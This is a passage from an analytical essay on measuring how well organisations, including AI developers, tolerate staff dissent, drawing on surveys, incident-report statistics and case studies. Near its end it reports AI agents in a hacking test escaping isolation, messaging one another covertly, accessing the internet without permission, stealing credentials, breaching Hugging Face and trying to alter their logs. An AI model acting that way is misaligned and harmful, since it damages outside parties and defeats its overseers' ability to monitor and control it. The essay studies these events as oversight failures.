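Edmondson tested the scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where 427 members of 51 teams completed it. Teams that felt safer also reported more learning behaviour, such as discussing errors and asking for feedback, with a correlation of 0.80. People who feel good about their team may give it high marks for everything, so she also asked managers outside each team who received its work to rate its learning and performance. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.60 with their ratings of learning and 0.47 with their ratings of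 performance. These are still strong relationships, but they come from one company at one time, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not show causation or fully separate psychological safety from trust.

Her interviews revealed a problem that the seven statements would largely miss. Some members of a product development team did not want to question the task management had given them, because they worried about "getting their hands slapped". The statements are about teammates, but this threat came from above the team.

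A questionnaire for hospitals covers more of the hierarchy. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released *Hospital Survey Version 2.0* in 2019 after a pilot with more than 4,300 staff at 25 hospitals. It has 40 items in ten groups. Four items on "communication openness" cover how often staff speak up about risks to patients, how often they speak up when someone with more authority is doing something unsafe, whether senior people are open to their concerns, and whether staff are afraid to ask questions. Four more, on "response to error", cover whether staff feel their mistakes are held against them, whether an event report seems to be about the person or the problem, whether the unit tries to learn rather than blame, and whether it supports the staff involved.

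The table sets both questionnaires against the four parts of tolerance.

| Part of tolerance | Psychological safety scale | Hospital survey | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to speak | Members can bring up tough issues | Staff speak up about risks, including to senior colleagues | Whether staff may object to decisions outside their own job |
| Freedom from penalty | Teammates hold mistakes against people or reject them | Staff are afraid to ask questions or feel blamed for mistakes | Whether objectors lose projects, meetings or promotions |
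| A hearing from someone with authority | Nothing | Senior people are open to concerns, and the supervisor acts on them | Whether a concern reaches someone who can change the decision |
| A reasoned answer | Nothing | Staff hear about changes that follow event reports | Whether anyone explains a decision to change nothing |

Neither questionnaire has an item on whether staff who object are given reasons for the outcome. The hospital item on telling staff about changes comes closest, but it misses concerns that a manager rejects, because these lead to no change, and they are the ones where the objector most needs an explanation. An AI developer could fill the gap by asking staff to recall the last time they objected to a safety decision and say whether somebody able to change it gave them a reason for the outcome.

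The hospital survey has a useful item on fragility. Staff say whether their supervisor wants them to work faster during busy times, even if it means taking shortcuts. An AI developer could easily replace "busy times" with "the month before a launch".

### Whether the answers predict anything

A questionnaire with sensible items may still be useless for measuring danger. The best test in a hazardous industry comes from American nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey scores from 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the country, with records kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own safety institute. Invitations went to 6,333 randomly chosen workers in the summer of 2010. About 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site.

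The final survey had 60 items in nine groups, including one on willingness to raise concerns. The table gives some of its correlations with problems at the plants in the year of the survey and the year after. A negative number means plants with better scores had fewer problems, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Problem | Overall score, 2010 | Overall score, 2011 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2010 | Willingness to raise concerns, 2011 |
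|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.38 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.24 (n.s.) |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.37 | −0.16 (n.s.) |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) | −0.04 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) |

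Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the overall score accounts for about 14% of the variation in shutdowns in 2010 and 7% in 2011. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but far too little to certify any single plant as safe. Morrow and colleagues ran 220 such correlations. If none reflected a real relationship, about 11 would look significant by chance. Many more did, so the general pattern is probably real, but it would be unwise to rely on any one correlation.

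The results are less helpful for deciding whether safety ethos and tolerance of dissent are distinct. Across the 63 sites, willingness to raise concerns had a correlation of 0.81 with management's perceived commitment to safety. When Morrow and colleagues put all nine groups of items into the same model, willingness to raise concerns did not significantly predict any of the problems independently of the other groups. The two may be closely linked at nuclear plants, or workers who like their management may answer every item favourably. There are too few sites and too much overlap between the measures to distinguish these explanations. The study's example of an item on willingness to raise concerns is also about being unafraid to report one's own mistake to a supervisor, which is different from telling a supervisor that they have made a mistake.

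The study also does not show that a better culture caused better performance, since a plant that runs smoothly may also put its staff in a good mood. Morrow and colleagues said that there is no established threshold for a healthy score. An earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory paper, *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, reports that at one plant, a specialised safety culture scale did not distinguish between groups that should have differed, so a scale cannot be assumed to work because of its name.

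### How a survey can mislead

Asking people to rate their own virtue is nearly useless. In the nuclear survey, the items on personal responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relationship to plant performance. Even good questions can produce misleading results, depending on who responds and how the company combines the answers.

Frightened people may not answer surveys, which can make fear look less common than it is. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 staff are afraid to object, and 40% of them complete the survey, compared with 80% of their colleagues. The company receives 680 responses, which most managers would consider a good rate. Only 120 of those come from frightened people, so fear appears to affect 18% of staff instead of 30%. Without information about the 320 people who didn't respond, the company could conclude only that between 12% and 44% of its staff were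 afraid. Two of the 53 teams that Edmondson approached returned no questionnaires and said they were busy. That may have been true, but it is worth visiting teams that don't respond to check.

People who have left do not answer either, so a lab's score tends to rise when its critics resign.

An average can also hide a single silenced team. If nine of ten equal-sized teams score 4.4 out of 5 for feeling able to object and the tenth scores 2, the company's average is 4.16, which looks fine. If the tenth team runs the tests for dangerous capabilities, it matters more than the other nine together. Teams in the same company do differ in this way, though not always by this much. At the furniture manufacturer, 39% of the variation in psychological safety lay between teams, on the measure of agreement that Edmondson used.

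Managers tend to think the climate is better than their staff do. For example, HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, while three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally.

These figures, which are not about AI developers, come from a survey that WRITER, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, ran with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between December 2025 and January 2026. WRITER (2026) gives the sample as 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the United States, Britain and several other European countries, across nearly 30 industries, although HRreview described it as British. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the employees as non-technical staff who use AI at work. WRITER's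 announcement of the survey does not include the 90% or 30% figure.

The two figures also conflict less than they seem to. If 70% of a company's employees feel safe, an executive who says that employees are comfortable is right about most of them, but would be wrong to assume that the other 30% have nothing important to report. Asking managers and their own teams the same question would give a fairer comparison.

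### Better ways of asking

Staff are more likely to be candid if someone outside the company runs the survey, keeps the raw answers and reports only totals. The outsider should publish response rates as well as scores, and break both down by team. Team breakdowns can weaken anonymity, because in a team of six a manager may be able to work out who gave the one angry answer. A common compromise is to combine teams below some minimum size, such as ten people. If the team that matters has only five members, an outsider will have to interview them instead.

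Vignettes, which are short invented stories, let people describe their workplace without confessing anything. A vignette might describe an engineer who finds that colleagues stopped a two-week test on day four. Staff could then say what would happen if she objected in writing, choosing from answers such as a delay, an explanation, polite thanks with no explanation, or quiet removal from planning meetings. Half of the staff, chosen at random, could read that the company had already announced the launch date, and the other half that it had not. If the first half expect worse treatment for her, staff believe that tolerance falls once leaders have committed themselves, as the fragile-ethos hypothesis predicts. That belief could still be wrong, because staff are predicting how an invented engineer would be treated.

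Exit interviews reach people whom surveys of current staff miss. They work best when an outsider conducts them a few months after the person has left and asks the same questions that current staff answer. A big difference between the two groups' answers would suggest that the company is losing its critics, though some people who leave will have ordinary grudges.

A list experiment protects people even from whoever runs the survey. Suppose 1,600 staff take part, divided at random into two groups of 800. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I changed teams this year", and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus a fifth: "In the past year I kept a safety concern to myself because I feared for my career." Nobody reveals which statements apply to them. Then:

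estimated share with a hidden concern = average count with the fifth statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.2 and 1.9, the estimate is 0.3, or 30% of staff. Suppose only 12% say yes when asked directly about the same statement. The gap of 18 percentage points is an estimate of the share of staff who are hiding their silence, so it is also a rough measure of fear.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. In a team of 20 it would be nearly 90 points, so the method cannot show whether a particular team is silenced. The method also fails if the fifth statement changes how people answer the other four. Anyone who counts all five statements as true reveals their answer to the fifth, so the four harmless statements should be ones that few people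 would agree with in full.

No single method overcomes all of these problems, which is a good reason to combine several. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes a large six-year study that combined a survey, individual interviews with managers and focus groups with other workers.

### Asking staff at AI developers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has worked with Coventry University to design a survey of frontier AI staff. The university's ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. They answer questions about which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. Depending on its wording, the question about evaluation could measure the part of tolerance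 that the older questionnaires neglect. The core section takes five minutes and the extended section takes ten.

AIWI does not ask respondents to prove who they are. Instead, it relies on its recruitment methods, questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for inconsistent or suspicious responses. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in the survey's introduction, but states in its list of common questions that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The promise may, for example, cover only metadata that could identify someone, but an engineer who is worried about being caught would want to know that before taking the survey.

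AIWI has said it will publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The results will describe only the people who chose to answer. Staff with a grievance may be more willing than most to take part, and frightened staff less willing, so the bias could go either way. AIWI does not compare or rank companies, which gives staff one less reason to flatter or punish their employer but means the results will not identify which developer has a problem.

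*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The concerns could be about capability or accuracy as well as safety, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. The result is close to that of Milliken and colleagues' interviews, in which 85% of part-time MBA students, most of whom had no connection to AI, recalled keeping quiet about something important. The survey is better treated as a lead for further research than as evidence that AI companies are unusually repressive. Its most useful detail may be the fear of losing equity, which would give staff at a fast-growing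 company a strong financial reason to stay quiet.

Interviews provide reasons and details that a percentage can't. The best-known early interviews were done for a report that Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote for the US State Department. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reports that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person worried that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought that their lab could not contain the advanced AI it expected to build soon. According to Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Protection against dismissal would not prevent that loss.

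The Gladstone interviews show that some insiders had serious concerns in 2024, but not how many, because Gladstone did not name the individuals or their companies, and the 200 experts were not a random sample of lab staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

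Such fears can exist even at a company that tolerates dissent very well. An employee who tells a journalist that a model is too dangerous to release may have told her manager the same thing, received a careful answer and remained unconvinced. To learn about tolerance, an interviewer has to ask whom the employee told, what that person could change, what answer she received and how colleagues treated her afterwards.

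### Who has the access to ask

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes anonymous staff surveys among its examples of a healthy risk culture, which gives developers a reason to ask some of these questions themselves. Such surveys might find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know which channels to use, and understand the company's safety framework. The question about comfort comes closest to measuring tolerance of dissent, because knowing the channels and the framework depends mostly on training.

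The code's other examples include room to challenge decisions, no retaliation against people who go to the authorities, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and enough independence and the right incentives for those who assess risks. Together they cover whether people may dissent, whether they are punished for it, and much of how they are heard. None requires the company to give reasons when it rejects an objection, and the code doesn't set a questionnaire, response rate or pass mark.

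Outsiders have recently gained much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access like that of employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. These evaluators could watch how a manager responds to an objection, which is better evidence than anyone's recollection of it. However, the terms Anthropic highlighted concern access and publication, and it is not clear that METR's remit includes surveying staff or judging the company's culture.

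OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and covers safety culture only if that scope includes it. All four are known mainly for studying AI models rather than workplaces. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

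The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will add a third group, outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. The term "internal controls" could cover a procedure for handling objections, or only locks, logs and sign-offs.

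Including culture in an assessment would not guarantee that assessors find problems. The NRC's inspectors can formally flag a plant where staff do not feel free to raise concerns, but Morrow and colleagues report that no American plant had an outstanding issue of this kind at the end of 2010 or 2011. Yet in 2010 the NRC received between 1 and 66 allegations from each site. Perhaps no plant deserved a formal finding, but the inspectors' threshold may also have been too high.

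The NRC has had trouble with its own culture too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, judged in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) that surveys of NRC employees showed too many feared reprisal. A junior auditor at a firm that audits AI developers could likewise be afraid to report something that would upset a large client, so it would be sensible to ask the auditors' staff the same questions as the developers' staff.

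## What incident reports reveal about an organisation

Incident reports record what staff told their employer at the time, whereas surveys and interviews depend on what people will tell a stranger. Most hazardous industries already collect these reports, and boards and regulators watch the total. If it doubles, twice as much may be going wrong, or staff may have become twice as willing to report it. A manager who mistakes greater willingness to report for worsening safety may discourage the people she most needs to hear from.

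### Better teams with more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who later developed the psychological safety scale, joined a team of Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. Her job was to find out whether well-run teams made fewer of them. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, the study covered eight randomly chosen units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had injured a patient or could have. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days.

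Edmondson also sent a survey about teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. The units whose members thought best of their nurse manager and of one another had the most errors. Error rates correlated with how well the manager coached staff (0.74), the quality of relationships (0.74) and how well members thought their unit performed (0.76).

The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients did not seem to explain the better teams' higher error rates. She came to suspect that these teams were only talking about mistakes more, rather than making more of them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error rates, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. According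 to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while managers of the open ones often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. In units with few recorded errors, nurses told the researchers that "heads will roll" (CIO Insight, *Organizational Behavior*).

The correlation between a manager's coaching and a unit's errors depended on how the investigators learned of the errors. It was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. If the well-led units had simply been more careless, their charts should have shown more errors too.

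With only eight units, however, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with error rates at 0.55, which was not significant either. Edmondson accepted that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors that were detected. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that error counts depend on who is willing to report, but it doesn't show which units were safest. If a hospital had disciplined the units with the highest counts, it might have punished its most honest staff.

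### Three unknowns behind one number

The problem is easier to see as a formula:

reports = problems × chance that someone notices a problem × chance that they then report it (reporting propensity)

The number of incident reports depends on three unknowns, so the count alone can't determine them. Three AI labs could each receive 12 reports in a year for very different reasons.

| | Problems | Chance of noticing | Reporting propensity | Reports |
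|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few problems, frank staff | 25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Poor monitoring, frank staff | 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Many problems, frightened staff | 200 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 12 |

Watching one lab over time does not solve this. Suppose new managers take over the frightened lab and start answering every report. Reporting propensity rises to 0.4, and the lab receives 48 reports in their first year, although it is no more dangerous than before. Staff then use those reports to fix three-quarters of the problems, and in the second year the count falls back to 12. A board that saw only the totals would think the new managers had caused a crisis and then returned the lab to normal, when they had made it four times safer.

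Even a correct estimate of how likely staff are to report incidents does not measure tolerance of dissent, because staff may fail to report for other reasons, such as exhaustion. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* (2017) compared injuries that 214 hospital employees described in a survey with the hospital's official register. The two matched for only 36% of injuries, and emotional exhaustion was the best predictor of underreporting.

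Someone finishing a double shift may skip an incident report because she wants to go home. Staff can also be willing to report injuries but reluctant to challenge managers.

### What the counts show in practice

Washington State University's *Accident Under-Reporting and Safety Climate* explains that accidents can go unreported at two stages: an employee may not tell the employer, or the employer may not tell the authorities. In 2008 the psychologist Tahira Probst and her colleagues Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti studied the second stage by comparing the official injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, while those with a positive one left out 47%.

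That is enough to reverse a comparison between companies. If a company with a poor climate has 200 injuries and one with a good climate has 100, the first will log 38 and the second 53, so the more dangerous company will look safer. The study does not show that the climate caused the omissions, since managers who neglect safety might also be careless with paperwork.

English hospitals provide a much larger test, because from 2003 a national system collected reports of incidents that had harmed patients or could have. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) analysed 18 months of reports from acute hospitals. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better ratings for risk management. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports. Falls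 are hard to overlook, so the smaller share suggests that staff were reporting more of other kinds of incident. The variety of reports may therefore be more informative than their number.

The National Patient Safety Agency, which ran the system, treated high and consistent reporting as a likely sign of a stronger safety culture (NPSA, 2009). Its chief executive, Martin Fletcher, went further in Clinical Services Journal's *Incident reporting improves*: "More reports do not mean more risks to patients."

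Later evidence gives only modest support to that view. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) used almost 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts and compared each trust's 2011 reporting rate with other information about the trust. The median trust received 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The table gives some of the correlations with reporting rate.

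| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff say they hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
| Staff say the trust treats people involved fairly | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Patients' overall rating of care | 0.09 (not significant) |
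| Death rate, adjusted for risk | −0.01 (not significant) |

The first four are in the direction the NPSA would have expected, but even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts. One reason may be that climate differs from ward to ward, as it did in Edmondson's study, and an average for a whole trust hides those differences.

The lack of any link with death rates is harder to interpret. About 70% of the reported incidents caused no harm, so deaths could be a poor check on them. Two real effects may also have cancelled out, if dangerous hospitals had more to report and safer ones reported more of what they had. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess how safe a hospital is, although regulators were already scrutinising them for that purpose. (They also wrote that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but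 their tables show no significant link with the overall rate, and more claims where staff reported more harm.)

### Boeing's sixfold rise

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Boeing later said that employees had submitted over 500% more reports through Speak Up, its internal reporting channel, in the first two months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. It presented the rise as progress towards a robust reporting culture.

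That may be right, but the sixfold rise could have other causes. After the accident, workers and managers were looking harder for defects, and some employees may have used Speak Up for concerns they would once have taken to a supervisor. If staff became twice as likely to notice a defect and three times as likely to report it, the count would rise sixfold without any change in the number of defects. A sixfold increase in defects alone would have the same effect, but that seems unlikely within two months.

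Congress ordered an expert panel after two earlier 737 MAX crashes, and in February 2024 the panel reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Employees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation and were unsure when to use each one. The panel had done most of its work before the accident, so its findings help explain why the earlier count of reports was low, but they cannot show that employees became less afraid afterwards. A better sign that fear had eased would be reports that continued after press coverage faded, from employees who gave their names and received an answer.

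### Who receives the reports

Fear of reporting an incident depends partly on who will read the report. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

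The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA knows about aviation but has no power to fine or ground pilots. Its staff remove names and other identifying details from a report before sharing its contents. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The arrangement closely resembles Reason's just culture, including the distinction between honest errors and behaviour that deserves punishment.

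The arrangement makes reporting safer but cannot make anyone act on the reports. When *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* was published, the aviation system held roughly 1.25 million reports and the much younger English hospital system over 4 million, yet long-term studies had found little evidence that care had become safer. Also, once NASA has removed the names, nobody can go back to a particular pilot with a reasoned answer, so any answer has to be a general one.

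A rise in reports to a regulator is also less reassuring than a rise in reports to a supervisor, because employees may turn to a regulator when they have given up on their managers. In Morrow and colleagues' nuclear survey, plants where workers were more willing to raise concerns had fewer allegations to the regulator the following year.

### Estimating what nobody reported

A second, independent list of incidents makes it possible to estimate how many are missing from the first. Suppose staff at an AI lab report 12 incidents in a year. A separate team searches the logs of model activity for the same period and finds 20, of which 6 are among those that staff reported. Staff therefore reported 6 of the 20 incidents that the log team found, or 30%. If those 20 are typical, staff reported 30% of all incidents, and the total is:

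estimated total = 12 × 20 ÷ 6 = 40

The two lists together contain only 26 different incidents, so about 14 are on neither.

| | Log team found it | Log team missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reported it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Staff did not report it | 14 | 14 (estimated) | 28 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. For incidents, the method assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, that somebody can tell when two entries describe the same event, and that every entry is a real incident. It also assumes that the chance of staff reporting an incident is unrelated to the chance of the log team finding it, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

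In practice, conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists. Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 incidents crash a server and the other 90 are inconspicuous. Staff and the log team each catch 90% of the crashes and 10% of the rest. Each list then contains 18 incidents and 9 are on both, so the formula gives a total of 36 instead of 100. Staff seem to have reported 50% of incidents when they reported 18%. Letting the log team read the staff reports before it starts searching also inflates the apparent reporting rate.

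The estimated total can also be too high, making staff seem less forthcoming than they are. This happens when the overlap is too small, either because staff don't report events they expect the logs to capture or because two descriptions of the same event aren't matched. A single year's figure is only a rough guide because the numbers are small. With four matches instead of six, the estimated total would be 60, and with eight it would be 30.

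The 30% also combines the chance that staff notice an incident with the reporting propensity, which is the chance that they report one they have noticed. Separating the two requires asking staff, in confidence, whether they noticed the 14 incidents that only the log team found. If they noticed 4 of them, they noticed 10 of the log team's 20 incidents and reported 6, so the chance of noticing is 0.5 and the reporting propensity is 0.6. If they noticed all 14, the propensity is 0.3. A lab in the first case needs better monitoring, while a lab in the second needs to find out why its staff don't report most of what they notice. Some people will claim not to have noticed incidents they chose not to report, so this method will tend to overestimate the propensity.

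Reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department identified harm to 299 of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. The inspector general's office then asked hospitals about 266 of the harm events. The hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). For 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. Making those staff less afraid to report would have changed little, because they did not think they had anything to report.

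*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, an earlier report from the same office (HHS OIG), estimated that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of harm. The difference does not necessarily reflect an improvement, because the later study also counted events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance.

According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals also reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that they were required to report to outside authorities. The sample is small, but if half of all incidents reach a company's records and a third of those reach the regulator, the regulator hears of one in six.

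### Why AI developers could do this

AI developers are unusually well placed to compile the second list, because they can record a model's actions, and often its written reasoning, as it works on a task. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour. It could compare what it found with what staff had raised at the time, and publish the overlap. Developers have to store the logs where models can't alter them, because some of the models in that incident tried to alter theirs.

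METR, a non-profit evaluator, wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, with access to transcripts and staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Like the count of medication errors, this total is hard to interpret, because a developer that searched its logs thoroughly and was frank with METR would have contributed more incidents than one that did neither.

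Logs of model activity do not record what managers do. If a manager cuts a safety test from fourteen days to four and an engineer decides not to object, no search of the model's transcripts will find her concern. The second list of such concerns would have to come from confidential interviews with current and former staff.

### Better indicators than a count

Some measures tell an outsider more than the total and do not require an estimate of how many problems exist.

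One measure of how willing staff are to speak up is the number of near misses they report for each harmful incident. Harm is hard to hide, but a near miss usually stays unknown unless somebody mentions it, so a high ratio suggests that people report things they could have kept quiet. In the English hospital data, there were about 2.4 reports of incidents without harm for each report of harm. But the ratio also depends on who is reporting. Reports from hospital pharmacies were especially likely to involve no harm, and doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths, so hiring more pharmacists could raise the ratio without making anyone more willing to speak up.

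A company can measure how slowly warnings travel by counting the days from when someone first notices a problem to when somebody who can stop the activity hears about it. It should publish its longest delays as well as the typical one, since a single warning that takes two months can matter more than fifty that take an hour. This measure leaves out the worst cases, the problems that never reach anyone with authority, so a company could look faster because its slowest warnings never arrived.

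The share of reports that receive an answer comes closest to measuring the fourth part of tolerance. An automatic acknowledgement should not count as an answer. If 50 people report concerns and 45 receive thanks, but only 10 receive a reason for the decision, the share is 20%.

Finally, a company can record whether its own staff, an automatic monitor or an outsider found each serious problem. If customers and journalists keep finding problems first, staff are either failing to notice them or failing to get anyone to listen.

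### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident prompted OpenAI to search its records. For weeks before the incident, AI agents had been leaving one another messages in an internal software store, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and readers can use its chronology to reconstruct much of who noticed what.

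| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
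| 5–6 July | After another alert, responders found that someone had taken control of the software store | OpenAI took the store offline and made changes, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken | OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

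People at OpenAI noticed the message board 41 days before 6 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware on 6 July of the board and of how significant the messages were. The tests resumed the next day, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

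Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Both descriptions were written with knowledge of what happened next. To judge the advice of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month and how many proved harmless.

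The chronology shows that staff noticed the problem, and contains no evidence that anybody punished them for mentioning it. The failure was in the third part of tolerance, a hearing from someone with the authority to act. Before the Challenger launch, the Thiokol engineers' objection likewise got no further than Marshall. The comparison is limited, though, because those engineers argued against the launch, whereas OpenAI does not mention anyone arguing that the tests should stop in its account of May and June. OpenAI also does not say whom the internal team told in May. The team may have raised the alarm and been ignored, or may have thought the agents' behaviour was a curiosity and told no one.

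The outside investigation was not designed to settle this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk, to examine the incident, and they received about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to staff. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that their agreement covered only the agents' conduct, so OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. Almost all of their data came from 7–13 July, after the team's observation in May and the advice of 27 June. OpenAI says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to this kind of incident.

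OpenAI also now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June the default was to continue. The burden of proof now falls on the people who want to carry on, whereas at NASA, before both shuttle disasters, it fell on the engineers who were worried. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to detect trouble sooner, and calculates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, an alert had reached responders two weeks before the breach, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the faster alarm.

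### A delay with two explanations

OpenAI published the dates when its staff noticed something and when it acted. A company that publishes only the total delay is much harder to judge. If a lab's model sends a false tip to a police website during a test and the lab tells the police two months later, the total delay doesn't show how much of that time passed before staff noticed.

Those two months include both the time before anybody at the lab noticed and the time between noticing and telling the police. If nobody noticed for 59 days and someone called the police on the sixtieth, the lab needs better monitoring, but its staff behaved well. If an engineer saw the tip on the second day and spent eight weeks trying to get a manager to act, the same delay is evidence of low tolerance of dissent. Publishing the dates when the first person noticed and when someone with authority found out would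 distinguish the two cases without naming anybody.

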